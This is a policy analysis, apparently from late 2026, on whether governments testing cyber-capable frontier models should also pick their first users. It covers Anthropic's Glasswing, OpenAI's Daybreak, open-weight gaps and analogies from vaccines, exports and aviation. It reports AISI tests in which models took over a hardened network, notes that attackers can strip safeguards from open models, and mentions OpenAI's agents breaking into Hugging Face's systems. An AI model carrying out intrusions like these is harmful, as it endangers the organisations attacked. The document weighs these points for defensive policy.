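Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases and exports could shift foreign sales to Chinese developers. Ball makes a related argument about investment. Companies building data centres expect to sell to the whole world, and he writes that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve the hundred companies the government allows. These forecasts date from June, when it wasn't clear how long the restrictions would last, and they include no figures on customers who switched.

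The damage to trust may last longer than the restrictions did. According to The Cognitive Revolution, foreign partners had told Ball they feared the Americans would turn the models off when they got angry, and he thought the June controls confirmed that fear. A foreign hospital that shares this fear might choose a weaker model that the US government can't switch off.

Restricting access also affects allied governments, which test models as well as use them. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. When the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold new models back from Britain's AI Security Institute, its control over access reduced safety testing.

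Some foreign customers may deserve to be excluded. If one of Anthropic's partners did have close links to China, US officials might have known more about them than the company did. The government can also keep foreigners out without having a role in customer selection. The Commerce Department did so in June with export controls, and it could use them again even if developers chose all their own customers.

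### What publishing the criteria would fix

The coalition wants the framework published. Stricter separation would take the government out of customer selection altogether, which addresses a different objection. In the table, publishing the framework is assumed to include publishing a reason for each decision, with names removed where necessary.

| Objection | Would published criteria and reasons meet it? | Would removing the government from customer selection meet it? |
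|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Mostly, if the criteria are specific enough for outsiders to check decisions against them | Yes for officials, but a developer could have favourites too |
| Advantage to large firms | Partly. Small firms could prepare, but some couldn't afford to qualify. | Not by itself, since a developer's criteria could be just as private |
| Credibility | Partly. Others could check the reasoning, but a finding of danger would still increase officials' influence. | Mostly, unless the testers also control the release decision |
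| Candour | Hardly at all | Only a little, because the power to delay a release creates the same temptation |
| Conflicting roles | No. Officials could publish a rule that favours the government's own needs. | Mostly, though the government would still test products that it buys |
| Accountability | Mostly, if applicants could also appeal | Officials would have less to answer for, but a company might owe applicants no explanation |
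| Prior restraint | Partly. Clear standards help, but developers would still need permission. | Yes for the choice of customers, but not for the release decision |
| Exclusion of foreigners | No. A published rule can still favour Americans. | Only if export controls don't exclude them anyway |

Publishing the rule for choosing customers would address much of what the coalition and De Mooy complain about. The strongest reason to go further is the conflict of roles, because officials could follow a published rule exactly and still be protecting their own supply of computing power. In April, a public rule reserving computing power for the government would have made the objection to Mythos customers more honest, but it would not have brought the 70 organisations any closer to getting the model.

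Publishing the criteria also achieves little if they are vague. The June order's aims for choosing partners are already public, and they are broad enough to justify almost any list. In the Center for American Progress's example, a rule limited to operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals would exclude both party committees, while a rule that admitted any organisation "important to national security" would let an official accept one and refuse the other.

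Removing the government's formal role has a similar weakness. Officials who kept their power over exports and contracts could still call a developer about its customers, and a developer that remembered what happened in June would probably listen.

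## What is gained when the government helps choose the first users?

If the government doesn't help choose the first users, the developer usually chooses them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run large early-access programmes for cyber defence, and their choices give some idea of what a government could add.

### Whom Anthropic admitted

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

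On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partner organisations, based in over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a more specific criterion for this group: a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

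White House officials had opposed a smaller expansion in April. Anthropic wrote that the June expansion followed several weeks of work with the US government and others, so officials may have influenced the list of users or only dropped their objection.

### How many flaws did the partners fix?

Finding flaws proved much easier than fixing them. By 22 May, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

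The totals were much larger by October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning added 5,500. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' figure comes from only 33 organisations, and reports just over 9,300 patches.

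Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher than the number reported. If Glasswing had about 200 members, those who didn't report would need to have found almost as many flaws each as those who did. But organisations that found many flaws may have been more willing to report.

The best outside count is less favorable. The security company VulnCheck tracks the public ledger where Anthropic records the flaws it finds in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that 217 of 37,966 flaws were marked as fixed, and only 15 of those fixes had come in the previous two months. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed 6, all low-severity.

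| Who reports it | What the count covers | Flaws | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May | Serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 |
| Punto Informatico, October, from Anthropic's figures | Flaws found by 33 partners and by Anthropic's own scanning | About 134,500 | Over 9,300 patches |
| VulnCheck, November | All findings in Anthropic's open-source ledger, many of them unverified | 37,966 | 217 |

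The ledger probably misses some repairs. VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. The ledger also leaves out the partners' own products, where most of the repairs seem to have happened. But outsiders can't check those repairs, and the security expert Bruce Schneier complained about this in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

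An organisation that owns its code can fix it faster than a volunteer can. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Access to the most capable model may therefore matter less than having staff who can fix the flaws a model finds.

### Whom OpenAI admitted

OpenAI's Daybreak programme is broader. By 3 September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use it, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Daybreak Blue offers the company's main models for common defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. Members include security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement.

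That day OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it hoped defenders would use within six months. It gave priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States.

These are priorities rather than full admission rules. On its sign-up page for companies that build security products, OpenAI warns that applying "does not guarantee program inclusion". OpenAI hasn't published how many flaws Daybreak members have repaired, so outsiders can't compare Daybreak's results with Glasswing's.

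### The best customer may not be the most exposed defender

A developer that gives out early access also chooses which business relationships to strengthen. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Glasswing and sell Mythos Preview through their cloud platforms. Amazon, Google and Broadcom supply Anthropic with computing power. Once the free credits run out, partners pay $25 per million tokens they send to the model and $125 per million it generates. A large firm that comes to depend on Mythos is therefore worth far more to Anthropic than a small water company.

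Concern for security can also lead the developer to favor customers with more staff to protect their systems. A rural hospital with two IT staff is more likely to have its password stolen than a bank with two hundred. If the thief then uses the model to attack someone, the developer will get much of the blame. This gives the developer a reason to refuse the hospital, even though the hospital's weak security is also a reason to help it.

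Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water and healthcare weren't well represented in its first group. Commercial bias could explain this, but so could a good defensive strategy, since fixing one flaw in Windows protects hospitals outside Glasswing. No outside study has tested whether business interests influenced either company's list.

Both companies have also spent money on defenders who can't pay. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund of credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). But credits cost an AI company less than their face value, and some recipients will later become paying customers.

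### What officials know

A government knows things about threats that a developer doesn't. A thirty-person company that makes one missile part would not qualify for early access under a test based on how many millions of people an attack would affect. But Jam Kraprayoon, quoted in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, writes that small contractors make up about 80% of the US defence industry and that Chinese groups have used them to get into the wider defence network. The Pentagon knows who its contractors are, and intelligence agencies may know which ones a foreign service is currently attacking.

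Officials may also know that an applicant is a bad choice, perhaps because an intruder is already inside its network. Without their warning, the developer would give the intruder access to a powerful model.

The first kind of knowledge justifies letting officials nominate customers, which requires no power over the rest of the list. The second kind comes closer to justifying a veto. A private warning might be enough, because few developers would want to supply a company after hearing that a foreign intelligence service had broken into it. But a developer might distrust a warning without evidence, and officials might be unable to share the evidence without exposing its source.

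Secret information is also the hardest kind for anyone outside government to challenge. An official who wants to exclude a company for political reasons can claim to have classified information about it. A court or an inspector with security clearance could check the claim, but the June order doesn't provide for such a check.

### Two developers, one hospital

Each developer sees only its own customers, so two developers may give early access to many of the same organisations. Suppose each has 100 early places and 80 organisations appear on both lists. Together they cover 120 organisations. If somebody could see both lists and give the 80 duplicate places to other organisations, they could cover 200.

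The developers would have trouble arranging this themselves, because competitors who divide up customers risk breaking antitrust law. A government could do it for them, and an independent body might also be able to. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might be the ideal home for projects like Glasswing in the medium term.

Checking the same product with two models can be useful because they may find different flaws, but they often find the same ones. VulnCheck counted 2 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November. But the government can sort out duplicate reports through Gold Eagle without deciding who uses which model.

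### Defenders no vendor would put first

The June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A government has a reason to care about them even if they never buy anything, because it has to deal with the consequences when a town loses its water supply. They're also slow to adapt. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open models, observes that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, can't change tactics in a week.

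A place on the list of first users may not help a hospital much. Kraprayoon argues that a hospital with a tight budget and a small security team won't become safer just by getting a powerful model. It needs tools that fit its existing work and people who can install them. A hospital also can't rewrite most of the software it runs, so it has to wait for the supplier's patch whether or not it has Mythos.

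The government could help more directly by paying for staff. The order, as published in the Federal Register, directs the White House budget office to look for existing grant money that could go to applicants developing AI tools for finding flaws, but it doesn't commit any new money.

OpenAI chose much the same priorities three months after the order. It's working with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides shared cyber defences to thousands of public organisations, on a pilot to train water utilities and other public defenders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many will take part at first. If the pilot works, it will show that a developer can reach small utilities through a partner that already knows them. Officials might still deserve some credit, since the order drew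 attention to these organisations first.

### From a test finding to a warning

Suppose testers discover during the 30-day review that a new model can break into a device that many utilities use for remote access. A government that both tests models and chooses their first users can offer the device's manufacturer early access the same afternoon. If a separate body chooses the users, someone has to notify it first, and secrecy rules may delay the message.

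Theo Bearman, another contributor to Rosen and O'Brien's piece, would go further and have the government use the model for defence during the review. The NSA could, for example, scan federal software while testers probe the safeguards.

A recent British case suggests that testers can spread a warning without choosing customers. On 1 December AISI published results from its hardest simulated company network, which has strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical run by the newer model took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

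The test overstates the danger to a well-run company because the models had no safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the network's design, published a response alongside the results. It told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days and to take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

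That advice reached everyone, but it was general. Testers can't describe a specific unpatched flaw in a public notice, so they would have to tell the manufacturer privately. They can do this without giving the manufacturer the model, although the manufacturer might then want to use it to look for related flaws.

### How long before attackers catch up?

A head start is useful only until attackers get an equally good tool. They could misuse the same model after its public release or wait for a similar open-weight model, whose safeguards they can remove.

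AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the second delay by matching each open model with the earlier closed model that performed about as well. The best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well as closed models released four months earlier on 70 short cyber tasks, but on simulated networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It trusts the network results less because they come from fewer tests.

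Barry later estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind, close to the top of that range. The estimate used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The two methods differ, so this doesn't show that the gap has grown.

Some evidence suggests the gap between open and restricted models is smaller. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, describes tests by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, against 81% for the most advanced cyber model OpenAI offers its trusted partners. This is a second-hand account of two tests, and it doesn't estimate how many months behind the open model is.

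The gap could also change with the next big advance. AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the same 4-to-7-month gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September, an open model could match it between January and April 2027.

### When is a head start worth the delay?

A 30-day review and a few weeks of partner access fit into this gap. If day 0 is when the developer would have released the model without intervention, the government has it until day 30, then partners get it, and everyone else gets it a few weeks later. An equal open model arrives on day 120 if the gap is four months, or day 210 if it's seven.

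Suppose every organisation needs 60 days with the model to find its own worst flaws, write patches and get them installed. An organisation is exposed if attackers get an equally capable tool before it finishes this work. Attackers get that tool on the day of general availability if the public version's safeguards fail, or when the open model is released if the safeguards hold.

The partners start on day 30 and finish on day 90, so they're never exposed if the safeguards hold. The table gives the other results in days of exposure.

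| Length of partner access | General availability | Safeguards fail: partners | Safeguards fail: everyone else | Safeguards hold, 4-month gap: everyone else | Safeguards hold, 7-month gap: everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 30 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 weeks | Day 51 | 39 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 days | Day 90 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 120 days | Day 150 | 0 | 90 with a 4-month gap, 60 with a 7-month gap | 90 | 0 |

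If the safeguards fail, three weeks of early access shortens the partners' exposure by 21 days. It doesn't make anyone else less secure, because the attackers also have to wait for access. Extending early access helps the partners further, up to 90 days, by which time they've finished their repairs.

If the safeguards hold, the head start gains nothing in this example, because the partners would have finished before the open model arrived anyway. With a four-month gap, every day of partner access beyond the first 30 leaves everyone else exposed for an extra day. A government therefore has a good reason to let partners go first when its tests show that the safeguards are weak, and much less reason when they're strong.

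The review also takes up some of the time. If partners get 60 days of access, the gap is four months and the safeguards hold, skipping the review would let everyone else finish on day 120, with no exposure instead of 30 days. But without the review, nobody would know whether the safeguards were likely to hold, so the review may still justify the 30 days of exposure.

The result changes for slow organisations. Suppose a hospital needs 180 days instead of 60, and the safeguards hold. It would finish on day 210 as a partner, but on day 231 if it had to wait for general availability on day 51. Waiting would leave it exposed for 21 more days, whether the gap is four months or seven. A software company that needs 60 days would gain nothing from being a partner. When safeguards are strong, there's a case for giving early places to slow defenders, as long as they can use them. This is the best argument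 for letting a government put hospitals and utilities on the list, since a developer would have little commercial reason to include them.

The example leaves out several factors. A day of exposure at a large hospital is worse than a day at a small shop. Attackers can study a patch to learn about the flaw it fixes, which endangers anyone who hasn't installed it. Restricting access might also make distillation harder for rivals, which would lengthen the gap. Defenders outside the programme can still use older commercial models or open ones. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

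The head starts in 2026 varied a lot. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, less than the average time maintainers took to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so most partners would have had time to find problems but not to fix them. Glasswing's first partners had about nine weeks before Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public.

### Could published rules do the same work?

Much of what officials know could go into a published rule. The rule could admit any water company that serves more than 50,000 people and protects its accounts with security keys, and any defence contractor that the Pentagon certifies. The developer could then apply the rule without asking anyone to approve each customer. Toh and Jain recommend that an independent body publish the criteria for each level of access and the evidence applicants must provide.

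Anthropic moved some way towards this on 6 October, when it combined Glasswing with another programme and created three tiers:

- **Defense:** for work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of finding flaws can apply. They must verify their identity.
- **Red Team:** adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own or a client's systems. Only organisations can apply, and they need stronger protection for their accounts.
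- **Specialized:** removes almost all restrictions, for testing systems such as power grids, flight controls and transfers between banks. Anthropic vets these members together with the US government.

According to CNA, all three tiers include Mythos 5.1, so an open-source maintainer can apply for Anthropic's strongest cyber model under public criteria. The government's known role is limited to users who could do the most damage. That is narrower than clearing every partner before a release, although the tiers don't rule out such clearance for the next covered model.

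A published rule can't reflect intelligence that arrives after it is written, and it doesn't settle who goes first if too many organisations qualify. But scarcity may be less of a problem than it was in April. Daybreak had 2,000 approved members by September, while Glasswing started with about 50.

Long restrictions also give the organisations with access power over those without it. The Economist made this argument in a leader that Mint republished after the June controls ended. It warned that if regulators held back several generations of models like Mythos, the few with access would become very powerful, and the eventual release would bring a sudden jump in capability that society would have no time to adjust to. It also thought a permanent block couldn't work, because Chinese developers would catch up within months, or a year at most.

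The Economist nevertheless supported an evaluation period followed by staggered release to trusted institutions, calling this "a good start" that "needs formalising". It argued that elected leaders should decide how much risk to accept but stop micromanaging the process and bargaining with AI companies. It would leave evaluation to industry bodies under government supervision, as in finance and electric power. A government could follow this advice by setting rules and an end date for early access, without approving individual customers.

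## How do other fields divide approval from allocation?

Long before frontier models existed, governments had to decide which products were acceptable and who could have them. They divide these decisions differently for vaccines, military-grade exports and aircraft. In a fourth case, early warnings about flaws in computer chips, private companies made the decisions.

### COVID-19 vaccines

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided whether the first COVID-19 vaccines were safe and effective enough for emergency use. An expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get them first. The states then distributed the doses.

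The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices met on 1 December 2020, while the FDA was still reviewing the first application for a COVID-19 vaccine, and recommended starting with about 21 million health workers and 3 million residents of long-term care facilities (Dooling, McClung and colleagues, 2020, *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices' Interim Recommendation for Allocating Initial Supplies*). The FDA authorised the first vaccine ten days later.

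The committee considered how the disease was spreading, how practical the vaccine would be to deliver, and ethical principles such as maximising benefits and reducing health inequities. It had discussed the evidence at seven public meetings. The CDC also promised that the decision would be "open for review". There are no comparable public criteria for selecting trusted partners.

Nursing home residents and health workers came first for different reasons. By mid-November, nursing homes had reported about 500,000 cases and 70,000 deaths among residents, or 14 deaths per 100 cases. Health workers had about 245,000 cases and 858 deaths, or fewer than 1 per 100. On deaths alone, residents should have come well ahead of health workers, but the committee also wanted to keep hospitals running. A similar argument can be made for giving a model first to companies whose software everyone else depends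 on.

The committee also used facts about the vaccines. Some needed ultracold storage, which large hospitals could manage more easily than small clinics. No trial had specifically studied care home residents, so members asked for extra safety monitoring in care homes. The FDA could supply this kind of information without any say in who was vaccinated first.

The committee's advice became less useful as the groups got larger. Healthcare Purchasing News' *ACIP updated interim recommendation for allocation of COVID-19 vaccine* puts one later priority group at about 129 million people, too many to give states much help in deciding whom to vaccinate next. States could also ignore the advice. Texas and Florida soon opened vaccination to everyone aged 65 or over, although the committee had put people aged 65 to 74 in a later group. In January the health secretary, whose department includes both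 the FDA and the CDC, urged all states to do the same. Having separate bodies didn't protect the order of priority from politics, but the dispute didn't reopen the FDA's decision.

The federal government was allocating doses it had bought, whereas a frontier model belongs to its developer. The developer can also withdraw a customer's access, but nobody can take back an injected dose. The biggest difference is that a dose given to the wrong person still protects that person, while a hacking tool given to the wrong person can help them attack a hospital.

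### Rationing and screening

Vaccine officials rationed a scarce good among people who could all safely have it. Officials who control dangerous goods usually screen applicants instead, to keep the goods away from people who might misuse them. Officials who ration compare applicants with each other because there isn't enough for everyone, while those who screen compare each applicant with a standard that any number can meet.

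More supply ends the need for rationing but not for screening. A lottery can be a fair way to ration among equally deserving applicants, but it would be a reckless way to screen them. An applicant who successfully appeals a failed security check takes nothing from anyone else, while one who wins a rationed place on appeal may displace another applicant.

Suppose five of the 40 applicants in the earlier example have such poor security that an intruder could easily steal their accounts. Screening would remove those five, but the developer would still have to ration ten places among the other 35. If it could support 35 customers, it could admit them all.

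In April, officials reportedly worried about unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, which was a reason to screen customers, and about computing power, which was a reason to ration access.

A limit on total risk turns screening back into rationing, because places can be scarce even when there is plenty of computing power. In the earlier misuse example, a limit of 0.5 expected break-ins a year allowed about 12 hostile accounts at the higher uplift. If 1 in 5,000 accounts at identity-checked businesses is hostile, the developer can open about 60,000 accounts before it reaches the limit. The next business would have to wait even if it had excellent security.

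### Exports with military uses

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles most US export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It considers the item and the recipient separately.

In US export control, the first step is to classify the item by its technical characteristics. Its classification and destination help determine whether the exporter needs a licence. The second step is to decide whether a particular user may have it. The Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security processed 3,700 classification requests and 37,943 licence applications in 2023. Exporters can classify many goods themselves, which helps explain why there were fewer classification requests.

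The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reviews export licence applications with the departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those three departments can each recommend approval or refusal, and disagreements go to a higher committee. Commerce skipped this kind of review when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

#### The validated end-user programme

An ordinary licence covers specified goods going from one US exporter to one user. In 2007 BIS created a programme that checks a user once and then lets suppliers ship approved goods to it without individual licences. BIS's *Validated End-User Program FAQs* describes how it works:

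1. The user, or an exporter on its behalf, applies for particular goods and particular facilities.
2. A committee from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes other agencies decides whether the user is reliable.
3. BIS publishes the user's name, its approved facilities and the goods each may receive.
4. The user keeps records and lets US officials inspect the facilities.

Approval has no time limit, but the government can change or revoke it at any time. A rejected applicant can supply new information and ask the same committee to reconsider. The applicant can also still receive goods under ordinary licences, according to BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*. An organisation that fails to become a trusted partner has no such alternative before general availability.

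The regulation lists factors such as the user's past compliance, its ability to prevent misuse, and its relationships with other companies. A 2024 addition covers data centres abroad, whose operators must report twice a year on who their customers are and how those customers use the computing power. The question of who the customers are and what they do with the service also arises when a cloud company builds an AI model into its own product.

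#### What happened in practice

The programme began before the United States had a specific agreement with China on inspecting member companies. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) recommended suspending the programme until there was one. Commerce disagreed, saying it could use a 2004 agreement, but it reached a new one with China in January 2009. The GAO report also found that only one of three approved semiconductor companies in China had received manufacturing equipment through the programme.

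A more serious problem arose in 2025, when BIS decided to remove Samsung, SK hynix and an Intel-named plant in China from the list. The rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), gives no reason. A BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), gives the commercial reason that foreign companies had a privilege their American competitors lacked. BIS does not accuse the companies of misusing equipment in either document.

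Samsung, SK hynix and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which had also lost its status, later got annual licences for 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. grants TSMC annual licence to import U.S. chipmaking tools into China* (2026). The government had therefore replaced their open-ended approval with one they must renew. The published criteria didn't prevent this, because the regulation lets officials consider factors it doesn't list. The companies did get 120 days to obtain licences, while Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice in June 2026.

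Involving several agencies hasn't worked smoothly either. In its 2025 audit, GAO reports that Defense officials found seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions after an interagency committee agreed to them. BIS acknowledged removing them in five cases, and said the conditions were redundant or didn't apply. Reviewers also had trouble getting information about foreign buyers. They sometimes recommended refusing an application just to start a formal dispute, which let them see the full file.

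Export screening is a closer comparison than vaccines for a model with strong hacking abilities, because the danger depends heavily on the user. But a developer can correct some screening mistakes more easily than BIS, because it can cut off access to a hosted model within minutes, while BIS can't remotely switch off a machine that has reached a factory in China. Cutting off access helps only if someone notices the misuse in time, and it doesn't undo a completed attack.

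### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft in several stages. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish a type certificate, which approves a design, from a production certificate, which allows a manufacturer to build copies of it. The FAA does not choose which airline buys the plane when it issues either certificate.

An airline needs a certificate from the FAA, which reviews its maintenance, crew training and management, among other things. It also needs permission to add a new type of aircraft to its fleet, and its pilots must qualify to fly it. These checks determine which airlines may operate the plane, but Boeing or Airbus agrees the order of deliveries with its customers, even when the aircraft is scarce. Waiting lists for popular models can last several years.

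Aviation's main recent failure was in safety review. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software while officials were deciding what training pilots would need. This happened even though the FAA had no power over which customers received Boeing's planes, so keeping safety officials out of customer selection doesn't guarantee that a company will be candid. A finding that pilots needed expensive training could still have hurt sales.

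The comparison with AI has limits. Mark and Scher use FAA certification as a template for controlling training, the release of weights and access to hosted models, but they accept that people use language models for very different purposes. The FAA looks mainly for incompetence because most airlines don't want to crash their planes. A model's gatekeeper also has to look for malice, since some users of a cyber model, for example, would want to attack people.

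Aircraft also change slowly. Certifying a new type often takes more than five years, and major design changes need further approval. A hosted model can improve without getting a new name, as Mythos Preview did between AISI's two tests. Mark and Scher write that AI approval would need to be more flexible than earlier approval systems have been.

The FAA can ground an aircraft if it finds a problem, as it did with the 737 MAX in March 2019. This resembles withdrawing a hosted model, but there is no equivalent for a model with public weights.

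### Early notice of Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the processors used in a large share of the world's computers. A malicious program could exploit them to read passwords and other data it shouldn't have been able to reach. Researchers told chipmakers in 2017, and the public found out on 3 January 2018.

The main criterion for telling a company about the flaws early was whether it could help with the repairs. No government body assessed the flaws or approved the list of companies that heard first. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, set the period of secrecy after consulting the affected companies, according to SecurityWeek. It usually gives companies 90 days to release a fix, but it allowed much longer because these flaws were complicated.

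PubKGroup, which covers government contracting, reports that Intel told Google, Microsoft, Apple, ARM, AMD, Lenovo and Alibaba about the flaws before it told the public. Lenovo and Alibaba are based in China, and PubKGroup plausibly infers that the Chinese government learned of the flaws from them, calling this "a near certainty."

The US government mostly learned about the flaws when everyone else did. Senator Bill Nelson complained that Chinese customers had known about them seven months before American officials did, according to Bay News 9 (2018). Senator John Thune said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before the disclosure, according to MeriTalk. No vendor had used CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies coordinate warnings about such flaws.

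Other organisations had reason to complain too. Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) reports that House leaders asked how the secrecy had affected sectors that weren't told about the flaws, such as health care. A hospital couldn't repair an Intel processor, but an early warning might have given it time to plan for the patches.

The companies had a good reason to keep the group small. The Hill's *House Energy and Commerce demands answers on Spectre and Meltdown cyber flaws* reports that even their critics accepted that attackers could use the information before patches were ready. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. News of the flaws came out only about a week before the planned date. Nelson himself said the flaws seemed to have been "patched reasonably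 well", CyberScoop reports, although he worried about the next ones.

Of the four cases, this is the closest to a head start for defenders, since the point was to repair software before attackers could exploit it. Unlike vaccine doses, warnings aren't scarce, because sending one to another company costs almost nothing. The risk of a leak is what limits the number of recipients. Because a developer can suspend a leaked model account but can't take back knowledge of a flaw, it can give early access to a hosted model to a larger group than it could safely tell about an unpatched flaw.

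Addressing the senators' complaint also doesn't require the government to choose the other recipients. It would have been enough to require the companies to notify a suitable agency, one they trusted not to exploit the flaws itself.

### Which arrangement does each case support?

| Case | Is supply scarce? | Where is the main hazard? | Can someone revoke access? | How fast does the product change? |
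|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | Yes, in the first months | In the product | No, after injection | Over months |
| Dual-use exports | Usually not | In the product and the user | Future shipments, but not delivered goods | Over years |
| Aircraft | Often | In the design and the operator's competence | Yes, the FAA can ground them | Over years |
| Early notice of flaws | No, but each recipient adds a risk of leaks | In the recipient | No | The secret loses its value once users install a patch |
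| Hosted frontier model | Sometimes | In the product and the user | Yes, but past harm remains | Sometimes within weeks |

The vaccine case supports separate bodies, mainly for rationing, where the choice involves public values as well as technical facts. The FDA could judge the evidence on safety while another group held public meetings about who needed protection most. That group did not have to screen recipients for security risks such as spying, so the case offers less support when selection requires it.

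The FAA certifies both aircraft designs and operators, which supports having one agency apply separate criteria to each. The aviation example also supports keeping government out of the final choice among qualified customers. An airline has to meet a general standard, but the FAA doesn't have to compare it with a competitor that wants the same plane. Much of the danger of favouritism comes from that comparison, so letting one agency set both standards may do little harm if it doesn't also choose among qualified customers.

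Export controls are weaker evidence for the same arrangement. BIS can classify a machine without deciding whether a particular factory should receive it, and published rules make the two decisions easier to tell apart. But the 2025 removals suggest that separate criteria offer limited protection when officials can add a commercial reason later.

When companies gave early notice of Meltdown and Spectre, public officials were among the people they left out. This is evidence against assuming that companies will think of everyone who needs to know. It doesn't support either arrangement, because no public body was approving anything.

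None of these systems had to approve a product that could change as quickly as a frontier model. Choosing customers again for every version would shorten the head start. Aviation and export rules offer a way to avoid this. An airline's certificate and a validated end user's status belong to the organisation and can outlast a particular plane or shipment. Similarly, a water company that passed a security check for one cyber model could keep its approval for the next version, unless a new test showed that the model had become dangerous enough to need a stricter check.

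## Which designs keep the two apart, and what does each cost?

Five designs cover most of the ways a government could test frontier models without freely choosing who gets them first. The United States and Britain already test models by agreement, and the European Commission can take a model off the market. The other designs are proposals. "Unspecified" in the table means the proposal leaves the point open.

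| Design | Trigger | Tester | Deadline | Power over release | Say over customers | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by agreement | Developer offers a model | CAISI or AISI | Whatever the two sides agree | None | None | Nothing to appeal |
| Mandatory test without a veto | One of the most capable models is about to go public | CAISI | Set by law. If CAISI misses it, the developer can release. | None | None | No refusal to appeal |
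| Test that can block release (EU) | Computing power used in training, or designation by the Commission | Developer, with the Commission able to run its own tests | None before release | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | No formal role | EU courts |
| Test that can block release (Third Way) | Training volume and capability | CAISI or a licensed private auditor | Unspecified, but any block must have a time limit | A failed model can't go public | Defenders of critical infrastructure go first | Unspecified |
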